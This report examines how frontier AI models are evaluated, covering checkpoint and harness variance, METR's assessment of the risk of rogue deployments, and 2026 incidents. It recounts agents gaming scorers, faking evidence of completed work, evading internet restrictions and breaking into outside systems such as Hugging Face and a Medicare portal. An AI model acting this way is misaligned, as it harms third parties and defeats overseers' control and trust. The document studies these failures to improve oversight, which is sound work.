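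Outside testers typically get only a checkpoint close to the final one, though some have had wider access. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* notes that Anthropic and OpenAI let British and American government testers try non-public versions of their classifiers. The testers found ways around the classifiers, and the companies used these findings to strengthen them. But a company's own researchers can work with earlier checkpoints, helpful-only versions and very large inference budgets. Apollo Research argued in September 2026 that tests of a final checkpoint could not have caught problems such as that summer's incident involving OpenAI's models and the model-sharing site Hugging Face, because these problems arose much earlier in development.

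### What a test of one variant in 20 could miss

Invented numbers can illustrate the size of the problem. Suppose a developer has 20 variants, whose pass rates on a test of hacking skill have a mean of 40% and a standard deviation of 8 points. If the scores are independent and follow a normal distribution, the best variant should score about

40 + 1.87 × 8 ≈ 55%

where 1.87 is how far, in standard deviations, the highest of 20 random draws lies above the mean on average. An evaluator who tests one variant at random should expect a score of 40%, which understates the developer's best by 15 points.

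The error matters most near a capability threshold. If the threshold is a 50% pass rate, a random variant has an 11% chance of reaching it, but there is an 89% chance that at least one of the 20 variants reaches it.

Real variants are not independent, because they usually share a base model. If pretraining went better than expected, all of them will probably do better than expected, and their scores will lie closer together. If each pair of scores has a correlation of ρ, the expected gap between the best variant and a random one is

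1.87 × 8 × √(1 − ρ)

The gap is about 7.5 points with a correlation of 0.75, and less than 5 with a correlation of 0.9. Two checkpoints saved a day apart may have nearly the same abilities, so testing either is enough, but a version produced after months of reinforcement learning may have little in common with the checkpoint it started from.

The correction applies if the 8 points are an evaluator's uncertainty about each variant before testing. If the developer has measured all 20 variants and found an 8-point spread in their scores, that spread already reflects their shared origin, and the gap is still about 15 points.

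### Two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two checkpoints of Mythos Preview on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network that a model has to take over in 32 steps. AISI estimates that this would take a person 20 hours. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, AISI reports that the earlier checkpoint was the first model to complete the exercise, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and getting through 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. The earlier Mythos Preview checkpoint could not complete a second exercise, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on industrial equipment.

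AISI later received a newer checkpoint. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this checkpoint completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10. AISI concluded that later versions of the same model can change estimates of what the best AI can do, even if no company has released a new model.

Ten attempts each are too few to establish that the newer checkpoint was better at "The Last Ones". It succeeded six times and the older one three times. If they were equally capable, chance would split those nine successes at least this unevenly about 37% of the time. AISI would have needed about 42 attempts with each checkpoint to have an 80% chance of confirming a real rise in the success rate from 30% to 60%, and a single attempt can use up to 100 million tokens.

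The "Cooling Tower" result makes a real improvement more likely. Assuming AISI also gave the earlier checkpoint ten attempts at that exercise, if the two checkpoints were equally capable, all three successes would go to the newer one only about one time in ten. The newer checkpoint was probably stronger, but these results aren't enough to tell by how much.

METR added Mythos Preview to its public chart in May 2026, but the result came from tests of an early version in March, so the chart could not show how a newer checkpoint would have done. AISI calculated that including Mythos Preview shortened the doubling time of METR's time horizons, at an 80% success rate, from 4.2 months to 4.

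### The same model with different software

A tester can also get very different results from a single checkpoint. One example comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games without instructions, in which a model has to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of the games. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 with two harnesses, the programs that connect a model to a test.

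ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. With the Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write down as it plays. The Provider Adapter harness uses features OpenAI designed for its models, which preserve their hidden reasoning between steps and condense long histories so that the models can build on earlier work.

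| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The choice of harness affected Astra's scores more than the amount of reasoning did. Astra scored higher with the Provider Adapter and no reasoning than with the Standard harness at maximum effort. At high effort, the Provider Adapter run also cost less, about $19,000 compared with about $41,000 for the Standard run, so a tester might spend more and still miss what the model can do.

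OpenAI had found a similar effect in its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored only 7.8% with the official harness, according to The Decoder. That harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that retaining the reasoning and condensing old context tripled the score. ARC Prize replied that it used a standard set-up to compare companies fairly.

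A common harness is better for comparing models from different companies, while testing with a developer's own software gives a better idea of what its staff could do with a model. For an early warning about internal use, evaluators need the result with the company's best software. However, ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test dangerous abilities, so the size of the jump is weak evidence of how much the same features would help with hacking or biology.

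A limited inference budget can hide abilities in the same way. AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens on each task in its main set of hacking tests so it can compare models over time. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt within that limit, and solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed it. On the network exercises, Mythos Preview's performance was still improving at the 100-million-token limit.

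### When a result carries over

Evaluators do not need to test every variant if a result from one also applies to others. They can most safely extend a reassuring result to an untested variant when both variants come from the same base model, the tested one is at least as capable, and the evaluators made a full effort to draw out its capabilities.

Variants that share a base model are more likely to have similar knowledge. If a helpful-only checkpoint can't plan a difficult chemical synthesis even with good tools, a version trained to refuse such requests is unlikely to manage it. Charnock and colleagues point out that if outsiders know an internal model is a fine-tuned or distilled version of a public one, they can also infer what safety training it probably had. Apollo Research suggests that an independent reviewer could examine sensitive material about a training run and publish only the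 conclusion. A reviewer could confirm in the same way that two variants share a base.

The tested variant also has to be stronger at the ability in question. A model that does better on general benchmarks may still be worse at hacking than a version fine-tuned for it, so a company may need to test one variant for cybersecurity and another for biology. Alarming results, by contrast, carry over from weaker variants to stronger ones. If a weaker variant can take over a network, evaluators should assume that a stronger one can too, unless they have evidence that later training removed the ability.

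A full effort means giving the model good tools, enough tokens and several attempts, which developers do not always do. Anthropic (2026) records in its policy changelog that some of its evaluations before October 2024 lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. Anthropic thought this was unlikely to have hidden much. But a low score obtained without such techniques may not even apply to the same model once staff connect it to better software.

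Test results about behaviour carry over from one model to another less easily than results about capabilities. Training can make a model more honest as it becomes more capable, or teach it to cheat at tests, so the most capable variant is not necessarily the one most likely to deceive its developer. Developers therefore need to repeat alignment tests even on variants whose capabilities they could reasonably infer from another model.

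### When a changed model needs new tests

Anthropic used to tie new tests to effective compute and months of fine-tuning, but now relies more on its own judgement of risk. Under version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all its public models and any internal model whose risks from misalignment or automated research significantly exceed those in an earlier report. These internal models include at least any the company uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

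Anthropic must also publish a separate analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of this kind than any it has publicly analysed. Staff may have started using the model before that determination. The rule for internal models does not mention chemical or biological weapons, so an internal variant with much better biology skills would not require a new analysis unless its risks from misalignment or automated research had also grown. A public model can require one if it is significantly more capable than the models whose weapons risks Anthropic has already analysed.

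The policy allows Anthropic to analyse similar models together if it justifies the grouping. This avoids dozens of nearly identical reports, but the company decides which models are similar and which increases in risk are significant. Readers of the Risk Report could check these decisions more easily if Anthropic listed the variants in each group and the tools and inference budgets it used to test them.

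OpenAI requires a safety review when a model moves to a new stage. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), which OpenAI published in November, describes three stages: research in closed environments, practical work by employees, and release to people outside the company. OpenAI evaluates both the model and its safeguards at each stage. A model must pass a review before staff can use it for practical work, as METR and Apollo had called for in 2025. But a change of stage is a less useful trigger for reviewing a model that employees already have, since further training or better tools could make it much more capable without moving it to another stage.

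OpenAI also applies some rules by capability level. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) requires monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as Sol. The rule applies to a new checkpoint above that level as soon as it exists, without anyone having to decide whether it counts as a new model. But using capability levels to schedule tests as well would require a quick way to measure each checkpoint's level.

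AISI has proposed using general benchmarks for this purpose. Evaluators would test for dangerous abilities when a model did better on the benchmarks than any earlier model, during training or after deployment. They would also retest after a significant update, a new tool, fine-tuning for a specific field or an advance elsewhere that let users get more out of the model. Of these rules, AISI's would work best for detecting changes in the surrounding software, which a rule about training would miss.

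Charnock and colleagues propose that developers include benchmark scores for internal models in reports every 90 days, and provide new scores sooner after any major update. The proposal would not require a report for every small change, because some of the relevant tests are expensive and difficult to run reliably. The 90-day limit would prevent a developer from avoiding reports indefinitely by making only small changes, but someone would still have to decide what counts as a major update.

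### Choosing what to test

A company could reasonably object that nobody can test every variant. At METR's pace, testing 20 variants one after another would take 20 to 40 weeks and about 20,000 attempts, and the company would have replaced most of them by then.

The most efficient alternative is to fully test only the strongest variant, which evaluators could try to identify by giving all 20 a quick test. In the earlier example, with independent scores, if quick-test results had a correlation of 0.8 with hacking ability, the top-scoring variant would have an expected pass rate of about 52%, close to the true best of 55%. If the correlation were only 0.5, it would be about 47%.

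Short tests can also overstate what the best variant can do. Suppose all 20 variants had a true pass rate of 40%, and an evaluator gave each of them ten attempts at a task. On average, the highest score would be almost 70%. The evaluator would have to retest the top scorer with fresh attempts to estimate its true pass rate.

Random sampling is a poor way to find the most dangerous variant. In the example, the best of five random variants would score only about 49% on average. But random sampling could help an outsider check whether the company had nominated its strongest model. Five random picks from the other 19 variants would include a better one 98% of the time if the company had nominated its tenth-best, and 47% of the time if it had nominated its third-best. These figures assume exact measurements. With noisy tests, the outsider would catch fewer misleading nominations.

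Outsiders need a complete list of variants to sample at random, and the company might not want to share one. Under OpenAI's November 2026 agreements with four outside assessors, Apollo was to receive "selected" unreleased models and training checkpoints, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Testing models chosen by the developer can be useful, but it gives no assurance about the variants left out. Wider access also brings security risks. A report by the British defence think tank RUSI (2026) matches types of access with the risks they create.

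Testing at fixed intervals stops a company from postponing tests by deciding that its latest changes are minor, but the right interval is hard to choose. Anthropic originally tested at least every three months, but completed one round three days late. It said the extra days had allowed staff to improve the tests, and it extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. But models can change greatly in six months, and a company with a fixed test date must still choose which variant to test.

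These methods work better together. A company could nominate its strongest variant in each dangerous field at fixed intervals. Outsiders could check the choice by testing a few variants picked at random, and retest early if a quick benchmark showed a large gain. This would require far fewer tests than examining every variant, but it would still depend on the company to give a complete list of variants and let evaluators use its best internal software.

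Evaluators can also assess the company as a whole, including what its most capable systems can do, how staff use them and whether its safeguards would hold if a better variant appeared next month. A strong safeguard can cover many variants, so evaluators don't need an exact score for each. But they need access to the company's records and staff, and a way to check what the company tells them. METR tried this approach with several developers in February and March 2026.

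## February to May 2026: a first outside assessment not tied to release

METR had been preparing to assess whole companies since at least autumn 2025. Until then it had mostly evaluated one model at a time, such as OpenAI's GPT-5 before its release. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) set out a plan to examine each company periodically for the risk of losing control of its AI systems and to combine the results into public reports on the whole industry.

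On 19 May 2026, METR published the *Frontier Risk Report*, the first outside assessment not tied to a model's release. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, and the report describes their internal models and safeguards between 16 February and 16 March.

### Assessing a company

Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models at the time, including their raw chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out as it works on a problem). The companies also told METR how staff used and monitored AI, what the models could do and how fast progress was. METR then wrote a private report for each company. After each company approved which non-public information METR could disclose, METR wrote the public report.

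A test at release is meant to establish whether one version of a model is safe enough for the public. METR assessed whether any AI agent working inside the company could cause serious trouble, given the company's safeguards. That depends on the models and on what staff let them do, which computers they can reach and who checks their work. Because METR sets the dates, a company cannot put off the assessment by postponing a release. METR also reviewed Anthropic's February risk report that spring, but in that review it checked the company's own analysis.

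METR assessed the danger of a "rogue deployment", in which a group of AI agents runs autonomously without human knowledge or permission. For example, an agent working on an experiment might start extra copies of itself on the company's computers and leave them running after the experiment ended. METR sorted its evidence into means (what harmful actions agents could take), motive (whether they might try) and opportunity (whether the company's safeguards would stop them).

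### Means

Agents were already doing a lot of the companies' engineering. Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, an article in an advocacy newsletter, quotes Anthropic as saying that AI wrote a large percentage of its code, and Google as saying that staff used AI in almost all work that involves writing code. These statements show that AI use was widespread, but not how much the agents did without supervision.

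METR used six benchmarks, four of them its own, and eight open-ended challenges, ranging from hacking METR's infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight. In MirrorCode, a benchmark METR built with Epoch AI, an agent has to recreate a complex program in a different programming language without seeing the original code. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents could complete MirrorCode tasks that would take a person weeks. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026) notes that the best models also completed almost all of METR's software engineering tasks, including some that take a professional 10 or 20 hours.

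The agents were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and predicting what an opponent would do. They did best when they could make many small attempts and quickly see whether each one had worked. An agent trying to keep a secret operation going cannot work like this, because a single failed attempt might expose it.

80,000 Hours gives the example of Claude Opus 4.7, which got $5,000 and four days of internet access to make as much money as possible. It earned nothing in any of four runs. This is weak evidence on its own, because an agent that succeeded half the time would still fail four times in a row about 6% of the time. METR's case is stronger because the same weakness appeared in several kinds of work.

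### Motive

An agent can have a motive for a rogue deployment without having a long-term plan. Developers train agents to complete tasks and usually limit their computing power, so an agent that has learned to finish a task by any available means might take more than it is allowed.

METR collected 44 incidents in which agents had deceived people or knowingly gone beyond what a user wanted. The incidents came from system cards and other public documents, private reports by the companies, and METR's own tests. One agent made a fake screenshot of a web app as evidence that it had finished the job. Another, asked to make a program run faster, disabled the timer that measured the program's speed.

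A third case was closer to a rogue deployment because the agent looked for outside resources that nobody had authorised, although only to complete its task. Claude Opus 4.6 had instructions to use an older OpenAI model, GPT-3.5, through an account that had no credit left. It reasoned that the scoring program would check only the answers, so it searched online for a free AI model and used that instead.

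The 44 incidents do not give a rate, because nobody has published how many tasks the agents did, and the companies could choose which incidents to report. METR's tests are more informative. On its longest tasks, agents cheated in at least 16% of the runs that appeared to succeed. On one programming task, Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts once METR made the task hard enough. Companies report much less cheating in their system cards. 80,000 Hours attributes the difference to task difficulty, since cheating becomes very common only when a task is extremely hard or impossible.

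Cheating also makes models look more capable than they are. If an agent appears to succeed in 50 of 100 runs but cheated in 16% of those successes, its real success rate is 42%, not the 50% an evaluator would get from the scores alone.

METR gave little weight to experiments that stage misbehaviour in artificial scenarios, or to benchmarks of how often models misbehave. Outside such scenarios, it knew of no case in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. There is therefore fairly good evidence that agents are motivated to take unauthorised shortcuts to complete a task, but much weaker evidence that they are motivated to carry on a lasting plot against the developer.

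### Opportunity

Agents often had the same permissions as the employees they worked for, and METR knew of no company with strict requirements for human oversight of the agents' actions. Some of the companies restricted access to model weights more tightly. 80,000 Hours reported in May that Anthropic and OpenAI required two people to approve such access and that Google DeepMind planned a similar rule. 80,000 Hours knew of no such protection at Meta.

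The companies' monitoring systems caught many instances of harmful behaviour but varied in quality. A METR researcher had found weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring, but METR judged that the models of the time would have had great difficulty exploiting them.

METR thought companies could probably catch harmful plans by reading their models' chains of thought. The companies told METR how their best models were built, and METR concluded from this information that none could carry out a long series of reasoning steps without writing them down. METR also looked at how models performed on four benchmarks without written reasoning.

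The companies told METR that they had not intentionally trained their models to make their reasoning look legible. Such training could produce reasoning that reads well but doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer. An outside tester can study the reasoning text, but has to rely mostly on the developer to learn how the model was trained.

### The conclusion

METR concluded that internal agents in February and March 2026 plausibly had the "means, motive, and opportunity to start small rogue deployments", but lacked the means to make them highly robust.

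80,000 Hours describes a small deployment as one that would use roughly as much computing power as the employee running the agent could access, and would escape that employee's casual attention. METR believed agents could not have hidden a large rogue deployment from an active investigation by the company, or kept one going against a high-priority effort to shut it down, according to the report as quoted in Futurism's *Top AI Models Showing Disturbing Behavior as They Become More Advanced*.

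METR's conclusion gives no probability, and the word "plausibly" is easy to leave out of a summary. 80,000 Hours, for example, introduced the report by saying that models "now have" the means, motive and opportunity, which is a stronger claim than METR made.

The reassuring half of the conclusion also depends on the company noticing a problem and investigating it, which can take time. In July 2026, OpenAI took at least a week to realise that its own models had broken into Hugging Face, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

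METR expected agents to become able to run substantially more robust rogue deployments "in the coming months". This was a general forecast that didn't give a specific date or name a company.

### What the companies could withhold

METR had more access to non-public information and more editorial independence in this pilot than in its earlier work with developers. But it wrote that it had not designed the pilot to provide robust accountability.

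Until a company had approved the use of its non-public information, it could leave without a public announcement. The company with the most embarrassing results would have the best reason to leave, so the companies that stayed might be safer than average. Readers cannot tell whether a fifth company took part and then withdrew. The option to leave also gave each company some leverage, since METR would have lost months of work if one had left late.

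Companies could also redact non-public information about themselves or have METR make it anonymous. METR disclosed a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it called this judgement subjective. It acknowledges that several interesting details supporting its main claims were redacted without notice. Readers therefore had to trust METR's judgement about which omissions mattered. They also could not tell which company needed to fix a problem when METR made the incident anonymous.

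The companies could not block the public report or any conclusion in it. METR sent them a draft a week before publication to notify them, and made minor edits after they commented. METR still had an incentive to stay on good terms with the companies.

METR acknowledges that it sometimes left out criticism of a company that it could not firmly defend and that mattered little to its main findings. It also set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. Careful authors drop claims that are hard to defend, but if METR demanded more evidence for criticism than for praise, its mistakes would tend to favour the companies. Without comparisons, a regulator could not use the report to decide which company to visit first.

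All of these pressures would make the companies look safer than they were. METR had little incentive to exaggerate the possibility of small rogue deployments, so its finding that they were possible is the more credible one. Its finding that agents could not make them robust deserves more caution, because a company with contrary evidence could have redacted it or left the assessment. METR would have flagged a redaction it thought changed the conclusion, but it could not flag information a company never gave it.

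Such terms varied across METR's later agreements with Anthropic. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed their October review, although it redacted nothing. They had agreed to the work before Anthropic announced new terms that month. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reported that the new terms let METR publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions. For its later study of acceleration at Anthropic, METR could also disclose whether the company had redacted anything and whether the findings depended significantly on the redacted material, according to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026).

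### What a periodic assessment can catch

METR's assessment could find broad agent permissions inside a company, gaps in the company's monitoring, and incidents it had kept private. A test of a finished model just before release could not have found the permissions or the gaps, and would not normally turn up the incidents. A company that fixed a gap in its monitoring would be better protected against its next model as well.

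The assessment could also cover a model sooner than a release test would. Anthropic began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February, eight days after METR's window opened and six weeks before the system card came out. METR tested an early version in March, although 80,000 Hours notes that METR did not say whether this was one of the models in the report. If METR had found a problem during the window, it could have told Anthropic weeks before the system card came out. The public had to wait for the report until 19 May, six weeks after the card, so it gave outsiders a fuller warning than a release test would have, but not an earlier one.

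The assessment covered Mythos Preview partly by luck, since it would have missed the model if the window had closed on 23 February. METR published the results 64 days after the window closed. If capability doubles every four months, the companies' best models would by then have been about 1.4 times as capable as those METR had examined.

Four companies volunteered, so their results are weak evidence about companies that did not take part, such as Elon Musk's xAI and the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Outsiders cannot tell whether a company that refuses outside scrutiny has weaker safeguards or just wants to protect its secrets.

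METR was also running out of tasks that were hard enough. In late 2025, most of the tasks used for its original time horizons took people eight hours or less, and it was building longer ones. Once a model completes nearly everything in a test, its score only sets a minimum for what it can do. METR therefore relied on a small number of open-ended challenges, on reports from the companies and on what it called "noteworthy absences of evidence", meaning that it had not seen things it would have expected from more capable agents. This evidence supports a judgement about agents' limits but can't measure how close agents are to overcoming them. In November, after the pilot, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to automated AI research were becoming harder to measure.

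The assessment also looked only at agents that act without permission. It did not examine how much a model could help a customer make a biological weapon, so companies would still need release tests for that kind of risk.

### The planned second round

METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026. On 23 October, its *Featured Research* page listed only one risk assessment, the first Frontier Risk Report, but the list shows published work, so a second round could already have begun. If capability kept doubling every four months and the second round's window opened in mid-December, nine months after the first one closed, the companies' best models would be almost five times as capable as those in the pilot.

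The companies can also decline to take part again. Secure AI Now wants Congress to make such assessments compulsory, which would prevent companies from quietly dropping out and would cover developers that did not volunteer. Such a law could build on METR's pilot, but METR wants clearer standards for what companies must disclose to the assessor and to the public.

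## Summer 2026: incidents during internal testing and use

Most of the agent misbehaviour that METR described in May 2026 was small in scale, such as faking a screenshot or disabling a timer. Over the next four months, OpenAI and Anthropic discovered that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during training and testing. These cases show that a model can do harm before its release, although some of the models involved were commercial products with their safeguards removed.

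### A result posted to GitHub

On 20 July, OpenAI described a test of the unreleased model that had disproved a well-known mathematical conjecture in the spring. The model was competing in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Staff had told it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but it instead followed the contest's instructions to post them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. It spent an hour getting around the restrictions on its internet access, whereas earlier models had given up.

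The main consequence was that OpenAI gave away a research result. It quickly closed the post, but other contestants had already seen the model's method, and six successive records built on it, including one from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7.

OpenAI suspended staff access to the model after this and similar incidents. Before restoring access, it replayed some earlier sessions with new monitoring. The monitoring caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the rest to be minor. In one of the missed cases, the model tried to stop every process it could on a shared computing system, but the command timed out.

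Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* notes that OpenAI seems to have disclosed the GitHub incident at least ten weeks after it happened. In the meantime, the company publicised the same model's success in mathematics without mentioning the incident.

### The attack on Hugging Face

A day later, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The agents had been taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had turned off some safeguards and let some agents reason for far longer than its customers' agents can. OpenAI had intended the agents to work separately, without internet access.

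The trouble had started during training, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). In May, agents found ways to leave messages for each other and to reach the internet, and an internal team noticed some of this late that month. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were misusing an internal software service. OpenAI's technical report says the on-call staff saw no need to stop the run. The service failed on 4 July. OpenAI rebuilt it and resumed testing on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again the next day.

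Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took passwords and other credentials, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face announced a breach on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July, OpenAI got an alert about agents attacking its own research systems. While investigating, it discovered that its models were probably behind the Hugging Face attack too.

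Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release and that only a few employees used. GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model running without its usual safeguards, also took part. The agents rarely gave up, even on tasks that may have been impossible. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. OpenAI also found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for cheating in this way.

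Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored so that they could fool the scoring program. They already had a way to produce the answers, but wrongly assumed that the program would check how they had obtained them.

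OpenAI chose the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the records that the researchers reviewed dated from 7 July or later. The review did not cover the incidents during training or OpenAI's own investigation, so it could not establish why the company had failed to act on the earlier warnings. The researchers had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, though they said the agents were often unreliable. OpenAI could redact non-public information, although the researchers wrote that they had disclosed any redaction important to their conclusions. A reader of an online version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms and called for the kind of access that American transport-accident investigators get.

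### Anthropic's three breaches

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that Claude models had broken into three real organisations in six of those runs. The models were told to attack fictional targets in an environment supplied by Irregular, an outside testing company. They were also told that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

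Each incident involved a different model:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target. It obtained credentials and access to several hundred rows of the company's data. It recognised in all four runs that the system was real, but did not stop.
- Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems, and used credentials stolen from one of them to get further into a security company's network. It had considered that this might be a real attack, but persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation.
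- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment. The false instructions support that view, but they do not fully excuse Opus 4.7, which kept going after it realised they were false. Anthropic thought Mythos 5 had gone too far, regardless of what the model believed about its surroundings. The newest model behaved best, but three incidents in different tests are too few to show that newer models are safer.

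### The Australian portal and a September training run

In September, the Australian government announced that an OpenAI agent had entered a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance programme, while researching medical spending. BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal* reports that the agent got around a restriction after the portal blocked its request for information, and opened files that were not public. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

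EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) reports that the agent, which it describes as a "research model", accessed the portal on 18 June. OpenAI learned of the access in August but did not notify the government until 10 September, when it emailed a general inbox. The government's systems had not detected the intrusion. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that emails and texts also revealed delays in Canberra.

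The Press Trust of India reported another OpenAI incident, on 20 September, in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). During a training run, an agent got past an internet restriction and sent a query to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and disclosed the incident within five days.

### Which cases involved internal models

| Incident | Status of the model | Stage | Who noticed | Time until outsiders learned of it |
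|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post to GitHub | Unreleased | Internal test | OpenAI | At least 10 weeks, though the post itself was public |
| Hugging Face attack | Mainly an unreleased research model, plus GPT-5.6 Sol with reduced safeguards | Capability test, after warning signs in training | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | 9 days from the start of the attack until OpenAI told Hugging Face, and 8 weeks from the agents' first use of the internet in May to public disclosure |
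| Anthropic's three breaches | Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 without their public safeguards, and an unreleased research model | Capability tests | Anthropic, in a later review | 12 to 17 weeks for the earliest, in April |
| Australian portal | A research model, probably unreleased | Training or evaluation (accounts differ) | OpenAI | 12 weeks for the government, 14 for the public |
| September training run | Still in training | Training | OpenAI | At most 5 days |

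The GitHub and Hugging Face cases are the strongest evidence that internal models can cause harm. Tests done only before a release would not have covered the main model in the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI did not plan to release it. The September incident also involved a model still in training, but Press Trust of India reported no damage from the incident.

GPT-5.6 Sol is evidence of a different problem, which is that a company can make a commercial model more dangerous by running it without its safeguards. The same applies to Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 if they were already on the market when the incidents happened. They may not have been, as Anthropic said only that the earliest incidents took place in April.

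The long delays would have limited what outsiders could do with the information, and companies have reasons to keep such incidents quiet. Transformer doubted that any of the three American state laws would have required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack, because their thresholds for reportable incidents are so high.

### Pauses in training and use

OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work involving the research model's family by 23 July. On 29 July it shut down another checkpoint from that family, which it had identified only after the earlier shutdown. A developer can have trouble finding every variant it is running, even in an emergency.

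OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. On 26 August, its largest planned run was still on hold while the company ran smaller tests, and it reported significant costs and delays to its research. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July, the day it found the first suspicious runs. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated summary, adds that the incidents led to a temporary halt in training. After the September incident, OpenAI said that for its most capable models it would pause evaluation, other training and any use involving tools.

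These pauses show that leading developers can interrupt their work when they consider the danger serious enough. But the companies decided for themselves when to stop and resume, and the summer's pauses came only after their models had broken into other organisations' systems.

### Could a test of the final checkpoint have caught it?

Apollo Research claims that testing a final checkpoint could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, and it is right about the timing. Agents were already getting around their restrictions in May, and the attack took place during a capability test. Agents might have done the damage before a final test revealed the danger.

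The claim is less convincing if it means that the final checkpoint would have appeared safe. The model still had the tendency when OpenAI tested it in July, and agents wrote openly about their plans in their reasoning. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model compromises systems outside its task. If the company had run such a test earlier, in a secure environment and with similarly difficult tasks, it would probably have seen the problem.

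Apollo Research argues that a scheming checkpoint can evade detection only if it acts covertly and its reasoning is one that evaluators cannot follow. If models are easier to catch scheming early in training than at the end, evaluators need to examine intermediate checkpoints. The Hugging Face agents sometimes falsified their records to deceive the scoring program, but their reasoning was easy to follow. The incident is therefore weak evidence that a final checkpoint can hide scheming, and better evidence that evaluators should watch how behaviour changes over a training run. When OpenAI later reviewed one of the runs that contributed to the model, it found that agents had increasingly probed its systems and shared data without permission as training went on.

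A release test might also have missed the problem in GPT-5.6 Sol if it had used the version that customers get. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that running a model with the instructions and software used in OpenAI's products could reduce its tendency to compromise outside systems more than 100-fold. A good result in that setting would not have shown that the model was safe in OpenAI's research environment.

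### Testing as a source of risk

In 2025, METR and Apollo called for companies to test models before staff use them. But a hard hacking test gives a model a reason and an opportunity to attack other systems, so testing earlier can also create the danger sooner. Tests by outside evaluators carry the same risk. In August, OpenAI reported that two external testing partners had found its models reaching the public internet during their evaluations, in incidents unrelated to Hugging Face. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) concluded that AI companies could no longer guarantee that agents would stay inside their test environments.

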